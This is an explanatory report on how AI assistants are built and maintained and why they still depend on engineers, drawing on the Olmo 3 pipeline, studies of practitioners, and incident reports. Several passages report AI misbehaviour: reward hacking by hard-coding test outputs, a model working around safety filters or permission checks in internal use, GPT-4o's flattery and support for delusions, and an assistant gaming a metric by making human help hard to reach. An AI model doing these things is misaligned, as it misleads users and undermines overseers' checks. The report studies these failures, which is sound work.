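# Why deployed AI systems depend on human engineers, and what self-maintaining systems would need

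## What it takes to build an AI assistant and keep it working

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as to draft a letter, fix code or track a parcel. Today's assistants are built around a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts which text is likely to come next from the text so far. Engineers train the model by running huge amounts of text through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. They also build software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and memory. The pipeline is the whole series of steps that turns data into a working product: data collection, training, testing, release, monitoring and updates.

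Programs do most of the work in that chain, but people make most of the decisions. Whether an assistant could one day do without those people depends on what the decisions are. Few companies publish enough to follow a model's development from start to finish, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions for the family of language models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

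### From web pages to a model that answers questions

The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the public web. Simple rules removed 84.6 per cent of them: a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length and on the share of symbols, and a filter that kept only English. Exact copies made up 67 per cent of the remainder, and two further passes removed near-copies and repeated boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion documents. A program can apply such rules to any number of pages, but somebody has to choose them. Without them, the team would have used most of its computing power on spam, repeats and languages it did not mean to cover.

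Filtering for privacy was harder. The team also gathered academic PDFs, and a conference paper and a bank statement can both contain a person's name and employer. A filter that looks only for personal details would keep both or remove both. The team instead chose to filter by whether a type of document is meant for the public. Human annotators identified the types that are not, and language models then used those results to remove 4.9 per cent of the pool.

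The next decision is how much code, science and general web text to put in the training mixture. Ettinger and colleagues automated much of this decision. They trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict test results from the mixture, and used a search program to find the mixture with the best predicted results. When they switched to tests that stressed mathematics, coding or question answering, the search returned a mixture that favoured that skill. Someone still has to choose the tests, because they define what the search optimises.

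The first round of training then ran over 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A shorter round followed on 100 billion better-chosen tokens, which the team selected by experiment. To judge a candidate dataset, they usually trained a model on five billion tokens of it plus five billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on ten billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources over 80 such trials and kept five. They also ran five rounds of larger tests on combinations of the promising sources, since a dataset that helps on its own may not help when mixed with others.

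A model fresh from this stage continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a usable assistant. For Olmo, this had three steps. The model first imitated worked examples, then learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it made attempts, a checker scored them, and training shifted the weights towards the attempts that scored well. The score is called the reward, and it stands in for good behaviour. Each domain needed its own checker. In mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a known one, and in coding, it ran the model's code against test cases. Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so a second language model scored each answer between 0 and 1.

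Training pushes up the reward, but the reward can rise without the behaviour its designers wanted, a well-known problem called reward hacking. For example, a program can pass every test by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, without solving the task. Somebody has to look at what the model is doing to detect this, because the reward alone suggests that the run is going well.

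Much of post-training still consists of trying things and looking at the results. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to theory being less developed for post-training than for the first round of training. They ran four learning rates (how far the weights move at each adjustment) side by side for 36 hours and compared the results. They also checked the candidates' behaviour informally, in what they call "vibe-tests". In one batch of chat data, they found too much role-play. A character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, which a benchmark score would probably not have revealed. The team capped every character at ten.

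Training and evaluating the model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. That includes crashes and restarts, including at least a day lost to instability in reinforcement learning. It excludes the earlier research, in which the team worked out its training recipe on smaller models. Because this was a modest model from late 2025, the example is better evidence of which decisions building a model involves than of who or what makes them at a large company now.

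The large companies disclose less, but what they do disclose follows the same outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, describes crawling the web, removing duplicates, and post-training the model towards the company's "constitution", a written statement of values. Anthropic also uses crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures.

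### Instructions, release and repair

A trained model cannot find a customer's parcel until someone connects it to the courier. If a shop wants an assistant to handle messages about orders, its engineers write a page of instructions with the returns policy, add tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and set a limit above which a person must approve a refund. Without that limit, a customer could get the assistant to issue a refund of any size. This surrounding software is called the harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* defines as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of where it is in a task.

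Harnesses grow as engineers respond to the agent's mistakes. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes the habit of engineering something after each mistake so that the agent cannot repeat it. Harnesses also account for part of what users take to be a better model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and it credits the two together with finishing computer-use tasks 1.9 times as fast.

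Before release, somebody has to decide whether the model is good enough, and for whom. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Outside testers' results informed the launch decision. If nobody makes that decision, the model either stays inside the company or reaches the public with its faults.

Testing found such faults in an earlier pair of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that the model had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed this by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives on Anthropic's website, and left the training fix for future models. An instruction takes effect at once and takes almost no work to add, but a business that runs the same model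 under its own instructions would presumably not get the fix. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic also noted a change to one of the safeguards, which now sends certain requests to an older model.

Monitoring follows release. Anthropic's checks on its own internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, a test with a thousand cases would most likely have shown none. The last step is updating, which sends engineers back to the beginning. The training data for Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, and the weights will hold nothing later until someone decides to train again.

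### The older design

Voice assistants of the previous generation needed people in different places. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the design behind Amazon's Alexa in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*. One component detects the assistant's name. Another turns speech into text, a third identifies the text's domain (such as music) and intention (such as playing a song), and a fourth matches the name in the request to an item in a catalogue. Other components choose the application to handle the request, manage the dialogue, word the reply and speak it.

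Each component learned from examples that people had labelled. A single domain typically required tens of thousands of utterances, and an annotation team could have hundreds of people, with separate teams for different components and languages. The labelling was also difficult. To label "How is the weather in Olympia?", for example, an annotator had to know whether the speaker was in the United States or Greece.

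Because separate teams built the parts, improving one could make the whole system worse. Given the request "play dancing on my own tiesto remix", a better language component would separate the song title from the artist. If the downstream music service expected the whole phrase as the title, the request would fail, even though the component's own accuracy score had gone up. New songs also caused errors. When a new song called "Home" became a hit overnight, the system kept playing older songs with that title until someone intervened manually. Liu, Guo and colleagues were proposing a replacement for this approach, so they had reason to emphasize its faults, but they had worked on the system and their examples are specific.

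In the language-model design, a single model does most of the understanding and replying, and a search tool can find yesterday's hit. This removes much of the labelling for separate components, but engineers now have to write instructions, test suites and checkers for reinforcement learning, and build a harness that may not suit the next model. One real gain is that they can make many repairs in plain English.

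### Four ways for the world to move

An assistant that worked at release can fail later even if nobody changes it. One cause is drift, a change over time in the assistant's inputs, or in the correct response to them, that can make it less accurate.

Suppose x is an input, such as a customer's message with the order details, and y is the correct way to classify it or respond. P(x) is how often each input arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is right given x. Their product, P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x), describes everything the assistant meets. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of three kinds of data shift, all of which can occur at the shop.

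**Covariate shift** occurs when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outputs doesn't, so P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x) while P_old(y|x) = P_new(y|x). In December, more of the shop's customers are buying gifts, and they ask about wrapping and delivery dates. The right reply to any given message is the same as in July, but messages that were rare in training are now more common. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives a close parallel, in which buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same.

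In **prior shift**, the proportions of the classes y change, but the distribution of inputs x within each class does not, so P_old(y) ≠ P_new(y) while P_old(x|y) = P_new(x|y). Suppose that one missing parcel in ten is lost and the other nine are late, and that the words "my parcel isn't here" appear in 30 per cent of messages about lost parcels and 10 per cent of messages about late ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a message with those words concerns a lost parcel is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 25 per cent. If a depot then burns down and four missing parcels in ten are lost, the chance rises to (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 67 per cent. The sensible response to the same message is now to send a replacement instead of asking the customer to wait a day.

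**Concept drift** is a change in the correct answers to the same inputs, so P_old(y|x) ≠ P_new(y|x). In the strict definition, the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. For example, suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. Customers who want to return a jumper after 20 days still write the same messages, but the correct answer has changed from yes to no.

Novelty falls outside all three definitions because the right y is not among the assistant's classes. For example, when the shop recalls a dangerous heater, customers send messages that are not returns, complaints or delivery questions. What counts as novel depends partly on how people defined the classes. Liu, Robertson and colleagues describe a system that has seen dogs and chickens labelled "animal" and is then shown a tiger, which is new to the system but can go under the same label. A language model has no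 fixed list of classes and will produce some reply to almost anything, so for the shop's assistant novelty probably means that no instruction, tool or training example covers what it should do.

These categories overlap more than the formulas suggest. The depot fire changed P(y|x) as well as P(y), and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that prior shift in general can do this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds a condition to keep covariate shift and prior shift from overlapping. Papers also define the terms differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts any change in P(x) as covariate drift and reserves "pure" for cases where P(y|x) stays the same, while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). An engineer who reports concept drift may therefore mean any of the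 three categories.

These distinctions matter for repair. A program can detect the December rush by comparing the messages with last summer's. It would miss the new returns policy, which doesn't change the messages, and the first sign of trouble would be returned jumpers arriving in the post. Someone has to tell the assistant about the policy, or collect new correct answers and compare the assistant's answers with them.

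### What a model can do with its weights fixed

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI outsources its learning to human experts, and write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". That is generally right about the weights, but it understates what the rest of the assistant can do. A language model responds to everything in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, so a customer who explains at the start of a conversation that the parcel was a birthday present need not explain it again. Live tools supply facts more recent than the training data. One new line of instructions is enough to put the 14-day returns period into effect.

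Information can also outlast a context window. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to do this. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows. Such an assistant could note on Monday that a courier's tracking page is unreliable and use the note on Thursday, without any change to its weights. But the note helps only if the assistant finds it at the right moment, and a mistaken note will keep misleading it until something removes it.

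### Keeping a goal, stretching it, choosing it

Maintenance means restoring or preserving performance on a goal that stays the same. For example, when the courier renames a field in its tracking data and order lookups fail, an engineer fixes the connection. Adaptation means changing the system to handle new conditions or tasks, as when the shop adds a procedure for recalls or starts serving customers in Spain. Goal selection means deciding what the system should pursue, such as whether the assistant should focus on limiting refunds or keeping customers, and whether it should try to sell them anything.

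The boundaries depend on how one states the goal. If the goal is to apply the shop's returns policy, then updating the assistant after the change to 14 days is maintenance, and the manager did the goal selection. Good maintenance can also preserve a bad goal. Suppose the shop rewards its assistant for every conversation that ends without a human colleague stepping in. An assistant that makes the human hard to reach will score well, and a flawless repair system would keep it scoring well. The Olmo mixture search divides the work in the same way, since people choose the tests and the search program finds the proportions.

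### Two ways to need fewer engineers

One way is automated engineering, in which AI agents do the pipeline work that engineers did. In its June system card, Anthropic lists an example of internal use in which Mythos 5, given a single prompt, hardened a pipeline for testing agents. This is an engineer's job, and an agent can do it even if the model that customers talk to remembers nothing and never changes.

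The other is learning in deployment, where a system changes its memory, instructions, code or weights because of what happens while it is in use. In an example from Liu, Guo and colleagues, a user asks for "Fearless", stops the Pink Floyd song that plays, gets it again on a second try, and then asks for "Fearless" by Taylor Swift. A system that learns from this can add the artist's name to the user's next "Play Fearless" request before the rest of the chain processes it. This doesn't require an annotator to label data or an engineer to start a retraining run, though engineers built the part that rewrites the request.

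Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. Engineering agents could keep the shop's assistant working for years even if it retained nothing from one customer to the next. A voice assistant could correct its mistakes with song requests every night and still need a person to update it when the music service changes its catalogue format.

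## What engineers report in interviews and surveys

Much of the evidence about who keeps AI systems working comes from asking the people who do it. Their answers describe the work well but are weaker evidence of how much of it a machine could take over.

### The work before language models

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained deployed models in products from chatbots to self-driving cars. The engineers continually repeated a cycle of collecting and labelling data, trying out changes, testing and releasing the few that helped, and then monitoring and repairing the released model.

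The engineers worried surprisingly little about slow drift. Many teams retrained on recent data, at intervals ranging from hours to months, and none had a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team started each training run as soon as the last one finished. A scheduled program can retrain a model without anyone working out what has drifted, but some teams had to wait for people to label new data first.

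An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions had been right. Another engineer, who dealt with frequent alerts, estimated that 90 per cent of them needed no immediate action. Most of the bugs engineers described were one-offs. In one case, a large code change flipped the correct answers in the training data, and the team caught the error only because someone read the code. The engineer who described it could think of no other way to have found it, because it would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

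Faults in data can take far longer to surface. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They found that 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data compounds and does damage later. Some teams trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models then failed on images with small specks of dust. The worst cascades took two to three years to appear.

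Retraining doesn't always help when the data is incomplete. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most past attacks were missing from the data. Retraining on the same records every night would not have added the missing attacks, which the patrollers knew about.

### How teams ran agents in 2025

By 2025, many teams paid for access to a large company's model instead of training their own. They used it to build agents, systems in which a language model uses tools and memory to carry out a task in several steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied such systems from April to November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Their main findings come from different groups of people,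 and some are based on far fewer than 86 answers because every survey question was optional.

| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People write the prompts, with or without a language model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
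| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers, several choices allowed |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |

The figure for prompts combines the 34 per cent who wrote them entirely by hand with the 45 per cent who also used a language model. Only 9 per cent used a program that searches for better prompts automatically.

Pan and colleagues describe the 74 per cent as depending primarily on human evaluation, but their survey shows only that human checking was common, not that it was the main method. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system, and 52 per cent ticked methods in which a model does the checking. With 31 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 86 per cent even if the sample had been random, which it was not.

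Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed laid out the agent's steps in advance. An agent for insurance claims, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order or do something else. Another agent, which diagnoses faults in live computer systems, can read those systems but not modify them, so it writes a report and an engineer acts on it. Such restrictions make the agents less capable, but the teams accepted this because a narrow agent is easier to predict and its mistakes do less harm.

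Checking is also harder in some jobs than others. A coding agent can compile its program and run the tests, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. It therefore makes sense to have an expert review the output first. The one team that let its agent explore freely used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where automatic tests checked the result.

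Prototypes and research systems in the full survey ran for more steps without human intervention than deployed ones did. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that teams deliberately limit agents' autonomy as release approaches. That is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so it may be that the more autonomous projects weren't released.

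### Why teams prefer prompts to tuning

Tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the team's own task. The resulting weights are specific to that model, so when the supplier releases a better one, the team has to prepare, tune and test again. If the team uses written instructions instead, it can give them directly to the new model, and an engineer can edit a sentence if something goes wrong. Two teams also said that off-the-shelf models already met their needs.

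Five of the 20 teams tuned models on examples, at least for some clients, and four of those five combined their tuned models with off-the-shelf ones. One other team used a model trained by reinforcement learning.

The same difficulty would affect an assistant that learned in deployment by changing its weights. When its owner replaced the model, whatever it had learned would be lost unless someone had saved the data it learned from and could train the new model on it. Lessons stored as text would be easier to carry over, though text also has problems when the model changes.

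### What breaks when the model changes

The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed could decide when to replace a model, and many kept an old version to fall back on. A team that uses a supplier's model has less control. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and it advises retesting every prompt whenever the model changes.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that their company, Tursio, built a search tool on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k that turns ordinary questions into database queries. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut down that model too.

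Tursio's old prompts had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but they passed only 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added a remark such as "could not find" where the next program expected only a list. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, but the old prompts had relied on the model to fill in what they left out. The team rewrote them with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This is a company's account of its own tests, but it shows how changing models can break a working system. Engineers adjust the prompts and the rest of the harness until everything works with one model, and the result depends partly on that model's undocumented behaviour.

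For this reason, some teams run old and new models side by side. Pan and colleagues cite one that builds a software development assistant. It uses the new model for the work its engineers have moved across and the old model for the rest. This lets the team delay the remaining migration, but only until the supplier withdraws the old model.

A new model can score higher on average and still cause this kind of breakage. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the models' labels at random, the procedure found no such changes. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on 300 instruction-following prompts rose by 1.9 points, but while performance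 reliably improved on 34 of those prompts, it reliably worsened on 25.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on the same prompts by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were allowed. Most people would ignore a stray line of formatting, but a program that expects an exact format may reject the whole answer. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, and they asked single questions instead of running agents, so a team can't use their shares to estimate how much of its own product will break.

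*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar trouble in a small manual trial of Anthropic's models. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier had silently changed something, but a model can give different answers to the same request even when nothing has changed, so one failure isn't enough to establish the cause.

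Much of the repair looks suitable for automation. Tursio's procedure is to run the tests, edit the prompts that fail, and run the tests again, which a coding agent could do. Writing the test questions was harder because it required a good understanding of the customers' data, and people still had to check that the questions made sense.

### Old complaints in new places

Several complaints from the earlier interviews persisted after the move to language models. Feedback still arrives late, as the insurance team found. Teams still build their own tests from real failures and have experts review the answers. They also keep adding rules. In 2022, one team's chatbot had a filter that blocked any suggested reply containing a time, because the model would make up opening hours. In 2025, such rules often went into the prompt. Of the deployed agents for which Pan and colleagues have figures, 12 per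 cent had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens.

Data faults have spread to new kinds of data. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends the earlier work on cascades to synthetic data, models' judgements of other models, and the context that engineers give agents.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is a more useful source on changes since 2025 than a vendor's poll, although companies partly funded the work. It reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering generally, using a scale from 0 (individual use) to 5 (systems that monitor and repair themselves). Seven companies had reached level 1, in which staff use AI assistants, four had reached level 2, in which agents handle limited tasks, and one had reached level 3, in which several agents share work under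 human direction. None reported level 4 or 5 in production. These results cannot update the 2025 percentages, because the questions and participants were different, but they are consistent with them.

All four companies at level 2 required a person at least to verify the agents' work. Verification gets harder as agents write more code, and two people at level 1 companies said that for some complex tasks, writing the code themselves was quicker than checking and debugging what the AI produced. But at one company, agents reviewed code and reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. That company also kept a searchable database of its code and documents for its agents, and keeping it up to date had become a substantial job. The company needed old model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce earlier results, so model retirement became an issue in its contracts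 with suppliers.

### Who answers, and what they leave out

None of these samples represents AI engineers in general. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and through events and an online course about agents, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams worked at late-stage or mature organisations. They also looked mainly at systems in use, which left out most of the failures. Sambasivan and colleagues chose difficult settings, so their 92 per cent can't be used to estimate how often a shop's assistant has a data cascade. Small interview studies are better for identifying kinds of problem than for measuring how common they are. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later account of the 18 interviews with engineers, reports that the main themes had emerged by the sixteenth interview.

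The answers also go out of date quickly. The interviewed teams that named their models in 2025 were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since surpassed all three. A team that limited one of those models to ten steps might choose differently today, or might keep the limit because its managers prefer it.

Interviews and surveys are limited by what people notice and remember, and by how the questions are worded. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, asked whether respondents' agents could execute actions such as editing files or running commands. Of 33 people, 32 chose at least one action. Their answers don't distinguish what a tool could do from what people used it for, or show how closely anyone supervised it. The ten-step figure has a similar weakness. It measures how far an agent can go before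 it needs a person's input, but not whether that person studies the result or approves it without reading it. Incident reports can catch faults that nobody mentions in an interview, and AI companies' surveys of their own staff cover people who may have access to newer models.

A preference for human control doesn't prove that the work can't be automated. Teams keep people involved for different reasons, and better AI would affect some of those reasons more than others. If an expert checks insurance decisions because no program can do it reliably, a better program could do much of that work. But one safety-regulated company in the 2026 interviews required two people to review code, and a more capable model would not by itself change such a requirement. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. They may be right, but a survey of what teams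 chose in 2025 cannot show how well their agents would have done with fewer restrictions.

Practitioners can also misjudge what agents can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents carried out research projects. Nine of 11 people surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents fixed their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug, which the researchers patched by hand. There were only two projects, however, and people still provided credentials and set up the workspace. One human expert who reviewed the papers thought the agents had drawn far too broad a conclusion from limited experiments, and another couldn't see why the research question mattered.

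## What logs and incident reports show about deployed systems

Logs capture routine events that people don't think to mention in interviews. The largest published set is now dated and covers Google's older prediction models. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed 3,000 pipelines that hundreds of Google teams ran over 130 days for products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. Google's software had logged when each step started and finished, and which data and models it used and produced.

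The pipelines trained more than 450,000 models. The average pipeline trained seven a day, but most trained about one a day and a few trained hundreds. Xin and colleagues say in one part of their paper that three in four models never went into service, and in another that about 80 per cent didn't. Even if the higher figure is right, about 90,000 new models went into service, or nearly 700 a day.

A model may go unused because it is no better than the current one, fails an automatic check, or is ready too soon after the last replacement, so an unused model isn't necessarily a failure. Data drift doesn't seem to be the main reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between a run's data and the previous run's was 0.109 for models that went into service and 0.099 for those that didn't. Changes to the training code also made little difference. A classifier trained on the logs could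 avoid half of the wasted computation without holding back any model that would have gone into service.

A pipeline that trains hundreds of models a day must be running largely by itself. For more typical pipelines, the logs don't show whether a run was scheduled or started by a developer after editing the code, or how many hours people spent. The sample also excludes pipelines that never deployed a model.

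### Microsoft's incident records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's incident database, dating from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers or engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, which explains part of the gap. Monitors can also miss a wrong answer if it arrives on time and without an error code.

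In a smaller set of severe incidents, the causes were infrastructure (27.2 per cent), configuration (24.5 per cent), bugs in code (21.5 per cent), incorrect use by customers (14.1 per cent) and mistakes by operators (12.7 per cent). Engineers fixed only 7.6 per cent by changing code. They returned to an earlier version in 15.2 per cent, and 19.7 per cent cleared up without help.

A newer study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs models for customers. Automatic alerts caught about 74 per cent before a customer complained. In 48 per cent, engineers decided only to monitor the system, usually because the problem was temporary, but each of those decisions still took somebody's time. Another 28 per cent needed an urgent change to code or configuration. A quarter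 of the May incidents took about 49 hours or longer to bring under control.

Neither study has a category for a model whose knowledge has gone out of date. This probably reflects what a cloud provider records more than how models fail. If a shop's assistant quotes last year's returns period, the servers are still working normally, so Microsoft wouldn't log an incident.

### Models that get worse with age

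To measure ageing directly, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets from four fields: weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They applied four standard methods to each: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They trained each model on one year of data up to a random date t₀, then tested it on data from dT days later. Their measure of ageing was

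E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A value of 2 means that this error has doubled since training.

Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of method and dataset, but they don't state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. Some models declined gradually. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then began to fail badly, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, so an alarm that detects only drift would trigger retraining that those models didn't need. A better alarm would measure the model's errors, but it would need a steady supply of correct answers to compare with the model's predictions.

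The 91 per cent figure doesn't apply to language models, although people have often used it as a statistic about AI in general. Each model behind the figure predicted a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature in Basel, from one year of records and could not look anything up. A language model does thousands of different tasks, so no single error rate covers them all. Some tasks depend on recent facts, which the model can often get from a search tool, while others, such as correcting grammar, hardly change from one year to the next.

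Language-model products often change because the company releases a new version. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced much of this increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

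A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. These mentions then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many of them in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. A gradual change in how readily a model agrees with people would be harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

A product can also seem to get worse because people use it differently. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained in autumn 2025 that it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team tested every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found that they performed equally well on a number of tests. But in a growing share of sessions, the program was replacing the conversation with a summary to free up space, and performance fell with each summary. Users were also connecting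 more tools. The team also found several small faults, including slightly worse results on some older hardware, but no large one that explained the complaints.

### Flattery, April 2025

Detailed incident reports show how faults got past the people whose job was to catch them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

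OpenAI's updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to the company's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company released it and later called that the wrong decision.

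OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt in response to early use and feedback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

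### Three faults at once, August 2025

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults. From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers configured for a much longer context window. The share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread requests across servers. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August made Thai or Chinese characters appear in some English answers.

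The third fault was in the software that picks each token after the model has calculated how probable the candidates are. In December 2024, engineers found that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a second bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on.

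Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. The company reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September, fixed the routing on 4 September, and withdrew the faulty token code from one model at a time between 4 and 12 September. It closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

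### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in the company's coding agent. Three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

On 4 March, engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In their tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users said the agent felt less intelligent, and most kept the default even after notices explained how to change it. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

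On 26 March, engineers released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

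The third change, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, one test showed a 3 per cent drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the company explained them. Anthropic says that specific examples sent by users made the repairs possible.

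### Sorting the causes

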